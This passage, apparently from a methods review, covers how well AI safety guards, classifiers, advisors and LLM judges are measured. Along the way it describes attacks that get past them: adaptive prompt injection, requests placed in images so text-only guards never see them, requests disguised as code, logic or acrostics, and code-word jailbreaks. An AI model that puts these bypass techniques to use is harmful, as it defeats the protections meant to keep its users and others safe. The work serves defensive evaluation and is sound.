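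Clustering also raises the limit this rule gives. If none of the 720 sessions above ended in harm, the limit would be 0.4% for independent sessions, but 2.3% for sessions equivalent to 131 independent ones. Without any harmful sessions, the data cannot show how similar the repeats are, so the cautious choice is to count only the 72 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 4%.

### Attacks that adapt

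A fixed set of attacks tests how a reviewer handles attackers who don't know about it. An *adaptive* attacker sees how the defended system responds and revises the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested existing prompt injection defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 points higher with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

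The adaptive tests used only 40 vulnerable cases per model because of the cost, so the rate for any single defence could easily be off by 15 points. The average gap between results on fixed and adaptive attacks is more reliable, and it is large enough that a score on fixed attacks alone is not a sound basis for choosing a reviewer.

But that gap doesn't measure the reviewer's marginal effect, because an attacker who adapts will usually do better against the stack without the reviewer too. To measure the marginal effect, testers have to let the attacker adapt to the stack both with and without the reviewer, with the same number of attempts and the same information about the defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed, for example, ran their search program against Vicuna with and without a safeguard.

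Adaptive tests also have weaknesses. Each configuration faces different attacks, so testers can't compare configurations attack by attack, and a lucky search can make a good defence look bad. Running several separate searches helps, but hundreds of prompts from one search are closely related, so they provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent attacks. The result also depends on the attacker's skill and budget. A successful attack shows that the reviewer can be beaten, but a failed search shows only that this attacker failed with this budget.

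Replay is therefore better for detecting a change between two versions of a stack, including harm the reviewer causes. A team that expects determined attackers also needs an adaptive test before it relies on the result.

### How to tell whether harm occurred

The most reliable evidence is a change in the environment. Lee and colleagues' simulator records whether the plant has lost a safety function, so nobody has to interpret what the operators wrote. For a coding agent, testers can compare the repository before and after the session to see whether a branch is missing. File checks miss harm that doesn't change any files, such as sending a password to an outside server, so the test environment has to record network traffic too.

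Even a check of this kind can count a broken test as a safe system. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, a formatting problem made the model server reject all 400 requests, and ASB reported an attack success rate of 0%. The problem was less obvious when Mistral-Nemo-12B was tested with a defence that puts markers around the user's task. The server rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases, and ASB reported a rate of 30.0%, compared with 30.5% without the defence. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success rose from 30.3% without the defence to 35.6% with it. The researchers' remedy is to add a third verdict, "inconclusive", and report how many cases received it in each configuration.

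When the harm is in the text itself, as with instructions for making a weapon, someone has to read it. Human labels are the usual standard, preferably from people who don't know which configuration produced the text. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so most large tests use an LLM judge. Although the judge is outside the guardrail stack, it makes the same kind of decision as a safety reviewer and can make the same mistakes.

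### When the judge is a language model

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Changing the judges' thresholds did not fix this, because their scores barely separated the two groups.

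That result comes only from responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of the output of many tests, so judges aren't necessarily wrong half the time in ordinary use. Without unflagged responses, the study also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. It does show that many of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were wrong, since by the paper's counts people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful.

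False positives especially distort results when the attacker gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the test counts an attack as successful when any of 100 responses is flagged, a set of 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of counting as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a repeated-sampling attack looked strongest until the researchers accounted for false positives, which made it the weakest.

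Disguised text causes the opposite error. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese requests disguised in 21 ways. The researchers, mostly from the Chinese companies SparkShield and iFLYTEK, found that the judges' recall ranged from 23% to 64% and their false-alarm rates from 3% to 69%. In two of the disguises, the first characters of successive pieces of text spell out the harmful message. These two drew unsafe responses more often than any others, but no judge caught more than about a quarter of the unsafe responses to either. A test using one of these judges would therefore have rated the models safest against the disguises that worked best on them. A panel of stronger models produced the reference labels and three experts checked samples, so some of the judges' errors may be disagreements between models.

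The wording of the judge's instructions can also change how many responses are judged harmful. In Zhang's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts that all defined harm in the same way. For one model, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that range remained when Zhang compared only prompts that had the same structure but different wording. For GPT-4.1, the range was just 2.1 points. Wording affected judgments most for copyright requests and not at all for harassment requests, so the problem is worst where people might also disagree about what counts as harm.

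*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether six LLM judges give the same verdicts when responses are translated or paraphrased. The judges were more consistent about violence and other obvious harms than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, unlike the other judges. High agreement can also be misleading when a judge gives nearly every response the same verdict, as Command-A did with the advice. Its safety verdicts matched in 98.7% of comparisons across languages, which was barely better than chance.

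*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that adding more judges did little good. Sometimes nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. Shared errors are a particular danger when the judge and the safety reviewer run on the same model, because an attack that fools the reviewer may also fool the judge, and the test will then record no harm.

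A better remedy is to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Let *h* be the true attack success rate, and let *R* and *f* now be the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. The judge will report a rate of

*hR* + (1 − *h*)*f*

so the true rate is the reported rate minus *f*, divided by *R* − *f*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates on a sample that people have also labelled, and including the uncertainty from that sample in the margin of error. The correction fails for a judge that is no better than chance, because *R* and *f* are then equal and the divisor is zero.

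If a judge has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, a true fall from 20% to 10% will appear as a fall from 24% to 17%. Detecting this smaller difference requires about 520 sessions per arm instead of about 200.

Testers also have to correct for the judge's errors separately in each configuration. An advisor, for example, may lead the guarded model to add warnings to its answers, which could make the judge less likely to flag harmless answers. If this lowered the judge's false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% while true attack success stayed at 20%, the reported attack success rate would fall from 24% to 20%, and the reviewer would wrongly get credit for the drop. Testers should have people label a random sample of responses from each configuration, including some that the judge rated safe.

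The 2026 studies propose other remedies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several positive verdicts before counting an attack as successful, and offers a set of 41 harmful requests for which the judges' average accuracy reached 70%. Using only requests that are easy to judge improves the measurement but leaves out the subtle cases for which a team might want an LLM reviewer. Zhang suggests publishing the exact prompt and reporting the range over several wordings. Yang and colleagues want every report to include the judge's recall, false-alarm rate and precision, and to explain what happened to disputed or unreadable verdicts. Any team that publishes an attack success rate based on a judge could follow these last suggestions now with little effort.

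### Decisions to make before the test

Developers improve a reviewer by studying its mistakes, so its score on the attacks they used will overstate how well it handles new ones. The final test needs attacks that the developers have not seen. Testers should hold back whole scenarios and whole kinds of attack rather than a random tenth of the prompts, because a random split may leave the same trick in both parts with different wording.

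Experimenters should also choose the main comparison in advance. A grid of guarded models and reviewers offers many possible comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect limits on what they may do, reports 270 separate McNemar tests on ten models without correcting for the number of tests. If no condition had any effect, up to about 13 tests would still be expected to pass the 5% level. *SudoBench* reasonably presents the tests as diagnostics and limits its conclusions to its own scenarios, but a company could announce one of those chance results as a finding. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for all the comparisons, not only those a user might want to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends analysing all the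 models together in a single statistical model that allows for related questions. This approach would also suit a grid of guarded models and reviewers.

The plan should specify how many sessions to run, how to treat failed runs, and how small a difference would count as no effect. Without that last figure, a team may take a statistically non-significant result from a test that was too small as proof that a reviewer does no harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits beforehand and also checks its method on two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find.

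Bounite and Iklassov show how an experiment planned in advance can detect a small effect. One defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, appeared to lower attack success on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. They then fixed a design before running it, testing eight new random tool orders, each with and without the defence. Attack success was lower with the defence in all eight, by 4.8 points on average.

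It also matters who pays for the test and who runs it. A company that sells a reviewer benefits if the test shows a large effect, and if it tests its own product it can choose the attacks, the baseline, the judge and which run to publish. For this reason, Bounite and Iklassov treat the evaluator as a possible adversary. They suggest that evaluators publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their random choices before the test and reveal the choices with the results, so that outsiders can check that nobody picked a favourable run. They had not done this for their own experiments. This method would not stop a company from choosing easy attacks. To prevent that, an outside group has to select the attacks and keep them from the developers until the reviewer is final.

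## Who stopped the attack: the reviewer or the model?

If a defended chatbot refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, its reviewer may have stopped anywhere from none to all 90 of them. A classifier in front of the guarded model can block a request, and the model can refuse whatever the classifier lets through. Published results usually add the blocks and refusals together and credit the total to the reviewer.

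*0%, 45%, or 99%* counts them separately. It studies guards that use hard gating, so the model never receives a blocked prompt and no response can be both a block and a refusal by the model. The researchers found the blocks by searching the stored responses for the guard's fixed refusal message. An LLM judge then identified the model's own refusals among the other responses. The guard's share of the refusals is

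guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

A team that has kept its test responses can calculate this without querying the guarded model again.

### One guard, three very different shares

The main comparison used WildGuard, which reads only text, to guard two open models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The researchers had not developed any of the guards.

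| What WildGuard received | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

For the 0% result, the researchers drew each request as ordinary, readable text inside an image. The typed part of the prompt contained only an instruction to answer the question in the image.

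The other two results come from disguised requests. One disguise scatters the request's words through a Python program that the model is asked to complete, and the other rewrites the request in formal logic. The model received the same disguised prompts for both results, and the only difference was whether WildGuard read those prompts or the original requests.

The researchers thought of this analysis only after collecting the data, so they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 sets of results they had not yet seen, and both predictions held. When they collected the disguised-request data a second time, WildGuard again blocked 28 to 30 prompts as sent and 98 when it read the original requests.

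### What reaches the guard

An attacker can reduce the guard's share of stopped attacks to zero by putting the request in an image instead of text. WildGuard blocked all 100 undisguised requests sent as text, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. Neither guard blocked any of the same requests when they were in images.

The total number of refusals can obscure whether the guard or the model stopped an attack. When the requests were in images, InternVL3 behind either text-only guard still refused 91 of 100, though the guards blocked none. Behind GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that reads images, all 100 were refused, 99 of them by the guard. Pixtral refuses much less on its own, so the difference between guards appears in its number of harmful answers, which was 60 with no guard, 59 with WildGuard and 2 with GuardReasoner-VL.

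A guard that blocks none of 100 harmful requests might be bad at recognising them. To check, the researchers repeated the test with 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless ones chosen because they tend to trigger refusals. As text, WildGuard blocked 13 of the ordinary requests and 78 of the others, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 and 10. So both guards were responding to the content, though WildGuard did so rather crudely. When the requests were put in images, both guards let through all 300, harmful and harmless.

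The zeros occurred because the guards never saw the images. Neither guard can take an image as input, and the test software removed the image before calling them. The counts alone don't show this, since an extremely lenient guard would produce the same zeros. Retraining these guards or changing their thresholds would therefore not help with images. The stack has to give the guard the image or text extracted from it, which can also lead it to block harmless requests. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of the harmful requests in images, but also 11 of the ordinary harmless ones and 81 of the difficult harmless ones.

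### What the evaluator lets the guard read

The 99% share could not occur in a real product, because a deployed guard receives the attacker's disguised prompt, not the plain request behind it. Giving WildGuard the plain request cut attack success to 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when it received the disguised prompts.

This mistake is easy to make because a test program has to store both the disguised prompt and the original request, which the judge needs to decide whether the answer was harmful. The researchers examined four other released test programs and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark keeps the two texts in neighbouring fields and doesn't mark which one a defence should read. The researchers found no published result inflated by this mistake, so it is a known risk but not yet known to be widespread.

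The mistake can also credit a defence with a drop in attack success that the test itself caused. ECSO, another defence in the study, prompts the guarded model to classify its own answer as harmful or not. If the answer is classified as harmful, ECSO has the model describe the attached image and then answer again without the image. When these later steps used the plain request, ECSO appeared to lower attack success by 8 to 38 points on InternVL3 and Pixtral. When they used what the attacker had sent, the change ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none of the four results was statistically significant.

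The researchers had predicted that the plain text helped ECSO detect harm. They tested this by supplying it to one step at a time. Supplying it only to the harm check made no significant difference. Supplying it only to the final answering step removed the attacker's disguise before the model answered, and lowered attack success on the requests disguised as code from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral.

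### Credit and causal effect

A guard can make a large share of the refusals and still have no marginal effect, if the model would have refused the same requests. The log doesn't record what the model would have done, because the model never received the blocked requests. The same study therefore also ran the models without a guard, and its counts show how much the two measures can differ. Each row covers 100 requests sent as text.

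| Guarded model | Guard | Requests | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share | Harmful answers without guard | Harmful answers with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | Llama Guard 3 | plain | 81 | 15 | 84% | 5 | 5 |
| Pixtral | Llama Guard 3 | plain | 81 | 10 | 89% | 45 | 9 |
| InternVL3 | WildGuard | disguised as code | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57 | 48 |
| Pixtral | WildGuard | disguised as logic | 30 | 43 | 41% | 51 | 31 |

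Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the 100 requests in front of each model, a recall of 81%, and its share of the refusals was similar for both. But it prevented 36 harmful answers from Pixtral and none from InternVL3, which refused 96 of the requests on its own. Llama Guard 3's conditional recall was about 80% for Pixtral. For InternVL3, it had only five harmful answers to prevent, too few for a useful estimate.

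WildGuard's share on Pixtral was less than half of Llama Guard's on InternVL3, but it prevented 20 harmful answers. About a third of its 30 blocks on Pixtral still did nothing to reduce harm. On InternVL3, WildGuard made 28 blocks and the number of harmful answers fell by nine, which was not statistically significant.

When a guard either blocks a request or passes it on unchanged, only the blocked requests can turn out differently, apart from random variation. A team can therefore measure the guard's effect with little effort by sending those requests to the unguarded model in an isolated environment and counting the harmful answers. This works less well for agents, because blocking one action changes what the agent does next.

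The same overlap affects false alarms. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found that, without a guard, InternVL3 refused 53% of a set of harmless requests and a Qwen model refused 26%. In all ten combinations of guard and model that the study tested, the guard blocked more harmless requests than it added to total refusals, because the model was already refusing some of them. Counting a guard's blocks therefore overstates both the false alarms it adds and the attacks it prevents.

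### When there is no block to count

An advisor never blocks anything, so its effect is hidden in the model's behaviour. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, ran into a similar problem with agents. In 900 runs, messages from an attacker's agent tried to get another agent to install a malicious program. The tests covered three agent programs, five commercial Chinese language models and three versions of the attack, with 20 runs of each combination. Han sorted the runs by what decided the outcome:

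- The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task, in 451 runs.
- The model began the harmful part and then stopped by itself in 124.
- The model went along with the attack, but a mechanism in the agent software, such as a list of permitted commands, stopped it in 82.
- The attack succeeded in 243.

The agent software stopped 9% of all the attacks, but a quarter of the 325 that got past the model. Its checks ran after the model's decision, so its blocks do not include attacks the model had already refused. These blocks are therefore better evidence of prevented harm than those of a guard that reads prompts before the model does.

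The 451 refusals are harder to interpret. One agent program, Hermes, adds a warning to incoming messages that the sender is untrusted, while another, OpenClaw, only notes how the message arrived. With the same five models, the refusal rate was 69% in Hermes and 35% in OpenClaw. Han then varied the labels, with 20 runs per condition, and found that marking content as untrusted made the models much better at recognising attacks. Yet all of these refusals count as the model's under the classification. A refusal prompted by an advisor's warning would count the same way, so measuring an advisor's effect requires a run without the advisor.

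### Stacks that mix rules and a language model

Attribution matters just as much when a defence combines fixed rules with an LLM. In *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues compared defences for an agent that reads files, web addresses and tables. One used fixed rules, one used an LLM to clean the agent's tool inputs and outputs, and a hybrid applied the rules first and called the LLM only when certain suspicious patterns appeared. The team, from two Brazilian universities, wrote both the defences and the attacks.

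During development, none of 228 attack runs succeeded against the hybrid, compared with 36 against the rules, 121 against the LLM and 204 with no defence. But the 228 runs covered only 19 different attacks, repeated with six backing models. The hybrid's advantage over the rules came entirely from the three attacks that the rules let through.

The researchers then froze the defences and wrote 42 new attacks and 20 harmless cases. The rules alone and the hybrid let through the same 23 attacks. The hybrid never called the LLM in 744 runs, which covered all 62 cases with four backing models and three repetitions. None of the new attacks contained the patterns that would have triggered a call. Reporting only the hybrid's success rate would have hidden the fact that only the rules were working.

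The LLM would not necessarily have improved the hybrid's results. Used alone, it let 255 of 504 attack runs succeed, about the same rate as the rules. It failed to return an answer in the required format in 33 runs, all of them attacks. The software was set to let the original content through in such cases, and all 33 attacks succeeded. Quincozes and colleagues also report the attack success rate without these failures, 47% instead of 51%, but they rightly treat the higher figure as the real result because a deployed system would have the same failures.

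How often a stack consults its LLM is also a poor measure of how useful the LLM is. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested a stack on 5,380 recorded agent sessions, 2,081 of them successful attacks. The first layer checks where the values in each tool call came from, the second compares doubtful values with an approved list, and an LLM judge decides what remains. The judge made 3.1% of the decisions when the first layer was a trained statistical classifier and 31% when it was a set of hand-written rules. The same judge handled ten times as much only because the earlier layers left more undecided, and the stack blocked about the same proportion of attacks in both versions (96.8% and 95.3%). The study's results without the judge leave out the sessions that the other layers couldn't decide, so they don't show what the judge adds. To measure that, the stack without the judge would have to allow or block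 those sessions by default.

The order of the layers also changes which one gets credit for a stop. On Yang's 560 test actions, if the rules run first, they get credit for 485 stops and the Opus judge for 68. If the judge runs first, it gets 501 and the rules get 52. The stack misses the same seven actions either way. In either order, only the judge stops 68 of the actions, and only the rules stop 52. To find both numbers, a team has to run the later layer on actions the earlier one has already blocked and record its verdict without acting on it, which is often called shadow mode.

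### What to log

To attribute each stop, an evaluator needs to record the following for every request or action:

- **An identifier for the attack**, shared with the run that leaves out the reviewer, so that the two outcomes can be compared.
- **The exact input each layer received**, including whether the software removed an image or a tool result first.
- **Each layer's verdict, in order**, or a note that the stack never called it. Quincozes and colleagues recommend recording which layer inspected each decision, which in their test would have exposed the unused LLM immediately.
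- **Errors and timeouts**, and whether the stack then allowed or blocked the content.
- **The versions of the rules, the instructions and the model that answered.** Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the model name recorded with each call revealed the switch.
- **What happened after a "review" verdict.** GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 dangerous actions that Yang's three other judges had missed, but eight of those catches were only requests for a human decision.
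- **The guarded model's raw response and the final outcome.** Han copied the traffic between the agent and the model at a gateway, where neither the agent nor the attacker could alter the record.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring agents in production, keeps many of these fields but leaves raw prompts and responses out of its routine metrics. It also cautions that block rates and disagreements between an active policy and one in shadow mode are not error rates. Estimating error rates requires a sample of cases for which someone has independently established the right answer.

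## Do reviewers of chat prompts and answers reduce harm?

Chat reviewers can clearly reduce one narrow kind of harm. Anthropic ran a fixed set of jailbreaks on the same Claude model with and without its classifiers for chemical-weapons questions. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The evidence for other chat reviewers is much weaker, mostly because testers scored the reviewers' verdicts without checking what the guarded model would have answered.

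### From a written policy to a blocked answer

A chat classifier starts from a policy. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the policy is a "constitution" that lists in plain English which topics are permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and which are forbidden, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

A team can prompt a general-purpose model with such a policy and ask for a verdict. Sharma and colleagues, who mostly work at Anthropic, trained dedicated classifiers instead. They had a model without safety training write questions and answers for both lists, translated and paraphrased these, and disguised some with known jailbreaks. They then trained Claude models to tell harmful text from harmless. Compared with prompted classifiers, the trained ones stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

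The input classifier scores the prompt. After each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. When that estimate passes a threshold, the stack stops the answer. The stack can't take back text the user has already seen, so the output classifier has to react early without reacting to harmless openings. To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues looked for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits.

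### Claude with and without its classifiers

The main test ran 5,681 jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, built from tricks that were not in the classifiers' training data. Each attempt asked one of ten questions about chemical weapons. An attempt succeeded if Claude didn't refuse and the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics that a model without safety training would cover.

If the classifiers induced no harm, Anthropic's figures of 86% and 4.4% imply that the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

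Anthropic built the classifiers, wrote the attacks and ran the grading. It also discarded attempts that failed against a model without safety training, which raised the baseline. The thousands of attempts covered only ten questions, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. These problems could not plausibly explain a fall of more than 80 points, but the 95% figure applies to these attacks, not to attackers in general.

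Sharma and colleagues made a second comparison using prompts from human red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They took a random tenth of the prompts and ran them against four configurations:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | 16% |
| Claude with safety training | 14% |
| The same, plus the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, plus both classifiers | 0.5% |

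The rates are low even without classifiers, probably because the red teamers were trying to get past the classifiers and often changed the question's meaning to do so. The classifiers still stopped about 96% of the attacks that would have succeeded, nearly the same share as in the main test.

However, these early classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make them unusable. They still performed much better than chance, since blocking 44% of prompts at random would have left an attack success rate of about 8%. An improved version refused about 1.7% of traffic and let through even fewer of the same attacks, although the red teamers had not targeted that version.

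The prompts came from a contest that Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that organises such contests. An estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports described one. Anthropic later wrote that one universal jailbreak had been found through a bounty programme for these first classifiers.

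The contest does not measure the classifiers' marginal effect, because nobody attacked an unguarded Claude under the same conditions. It did reveal a failure that classifier scores would have missed. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its software had kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier correctly flagged the answer.

### A cheaper successor

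Two kinds of attack still got past these classifiers. Attackers could scatter a question across a long document, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so the answer looked harmless on its own.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the question. To reduce the compute required, they then put a less demanding check in front of it. In the final version, a probe of Claude's internal activations sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

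Red teamers attacked four systems. The table shows the number of serious jailbreaks, which are attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail a model without safeguards gives.

| System | Guarded model | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
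| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The drop in computing overhead is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the original.

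There is weaker evidence that the final system is also harder to break. If it were no better than the system in the top row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and at most one about 12% of the time. The guarded models also differ, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the earlier study found that most of the protection came from the classifiers. All four systems had classifiers, so the table can't show how much harm any of them prevented.

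Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who the testers are. No one in the bounty programme found one for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But in the newer study, the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from something other than the new design, such as different training or thresholds.

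Attack success rates may also understate the benefit of classifiers, because attackers have to disguise their questions and answers to get past them, and this can make the guarded model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two such disguises. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive much worse advice, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that weaken the model less.

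### Switching to a weaker model

A classifier can also trigger a milder response than a refusal. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in 2026, has safeguards for areas such as cybersecurity. When a classifier fires, the stack passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For some requests about developing advanced AI models, Anthropic first planned to alter the prompt or steer the model without telling the user, but it dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism.

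Switching to an older model can reduce harm even if that model never refuses. According to the training company Data Science Dojo, Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but fewer guardrails, found and exploited software vulnerabilities in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. These figures measure what the models can do, not how often attackers get past Fable's classifiers.

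Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions are diverted, but the share can be much higher for technical work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) gives results for *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of difficult tasks for agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average across all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them.

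In its system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. The jailbreak finding applies to the model with its safeguards on. Running the same attacks against Mythos 5.1 would show how much of the protection comes from the classifiers.

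### Does advice reduce harm?

Huang and colleagues, who prefer advice to blocking, built GuardAdvisor. The stack adds GuardAdvisor's explanation to a prompt unless GuardAdvisor labels the prompt entirely harmless.

The researchers gathered more than 208,000 prompts from over 55 public datasets, had DeepSeek-R1 write an explanation for each, and trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to imitate these explanations. At that stage, the model classified 98% of harmful prompts correctly but only 69% of harmless ones. They then trained it further with rewards from an LLM judge, which checked whether the model's label was right and its explanation consistent. The final version correctly classified 86% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones.

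For the main result, an LLM judge compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without advice. "Noisy" prompts contain typos or odd formatting. "Honesty" prompts ask for something the model can't do, such as giving a live weather forecast.

| Source of the advice | Noisy prompts: better with / without advice | Honesty prompts: better with / without advice |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63% / 34% | 69% / 28% |
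| GPT-4o-mini | 46% / 52% | 64% / 34% |
| GPT-4o | 39% / 59% | 54% / 44% |

GuardAdvisor improved the answers in both categories, but all of these prompts are harmless, so the comparison measures answer quality rather than harm. It also somewhat favours the advice, because the judge's instructions for honesty prompts put the most weight on admitting limitations, which the advice tells the model to do. For noisy prompts, the advice can include a cleaned-up copy of the user's text. Advice from GPT-4o, a stronger general-purpose model, made answers to noisy prompts worse more often than better.

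For harmful prompts, Huang and colleagues offer a proof instead of an experiment. Let β be the largest share of flagged harmful prompts that the guarded model still answers unsafely after reading the advice. Then

risk with advice ≤ risk with blocking + β

This is correct, but it is reassuring only if β is small, and they never measure β. They argue that it should be very small because a clear explanation makes a refusal more likely. They also show that β can be zero if the software forces the model to refuse whenever the advisor flags harm, but that turns the advisor back into a classifier.

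Measuring β would have been easy. Their test set contains 3,063 harmful prompts, and GuardAdvisor should flag about 2,600 of them. Running those flagged prompts through the guarded model would have given an upper limit on β less than three percentage points above the measured rate, by the formula in their proof. Running them again without the advice would have shown the advice's marginal effect.

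The claim that advice substantially reduces over-refusal also lacks a direct test, because Huang and colleagues don't report how often the guarded model refused harmless prompts with and without advice. The claim is based on GuardAdvisor's accuracy on harmless prompts and on two worked examples (a request for an erotic story and a question about sex education).

They estimate that GuardAdvisor adds between 2% and 10% to response time, depending on how many prompts are harmful. GuardAdvisor takes 22 milliseconds, compared with 842 for an ordinary answer from Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the remaining delay comes from answering flagged prompts a second time. The estimate counts second answers only for harmful prompts, but GuardAdvisor also triggers them for typos and honesty concerns. If a fifth of ordinary prompts had such problems, the added delay for Llama would be about 23%. Running both models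 at once and stopping the unneeded answer would reduce the delay.

### A stack with no successful attacks

Adding a second reviewer can produce a perfect score in a test that doesn't measure the drawbacks of the whole stack. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, Slater (2025), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, both designed and tested a new defence placed behind Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's classifier. GPT-4o checks each answer before the user sees it. When it blocks an answer, another model writes a rule to stop similar prompts in future.

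Llama Guard 4 blocked 479 of 520 harmful prompts. Slater sent the other 41 to the new defence, which stopped all of them, five with newly written rules and 36 with GPT-4o. The stack's reported attack success rate is 0%.

But in Slater's data, Llama Guard 4 also flagged 224 of 520 harmless prompts (43%). Huang and colleagues likewise found that it misclassified 36% of their 5,711 harmless prompts. Slater acknowledges that the stack "inherits" the 43% rate and recommends it only where stopping every attack justifies flagging that many harmless prompts.

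The full stack would block at least 43% of harmless prompts, but the exact rate is unknown because Slater never ran harmless prompts through both layers. The second layer would have seen the 296 harmless prompts that Llama Guard 4 let through. In a separate check, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless exchanges. At that rate, it would block about 12 of the 296 prompts, raising the total to 45%, and the new rules could block more.

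Slater also counts every prompt that Llama Guard 4 missed as a successful attack, without checking whether a guarded model would have answered it. In another of Slater's experiments, three small chat models refused between 15% and 84% of the same 520 prompts on their own. If they refused the 41 missed prompts at the same rates, about 35 would succeed against the least cautious model and about 7 against the most cautious.

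There is also no independent check that the 36 answers GPT-4o blocked were harmful. One prompt that led to a new rule was "How to pick a lock". A better test would run all 1,040 prompts against a guarded model alone, with each defence separately, and with both, and have someone other than GPT-4o judge the answers.

### What guard-model leaderboards leave out

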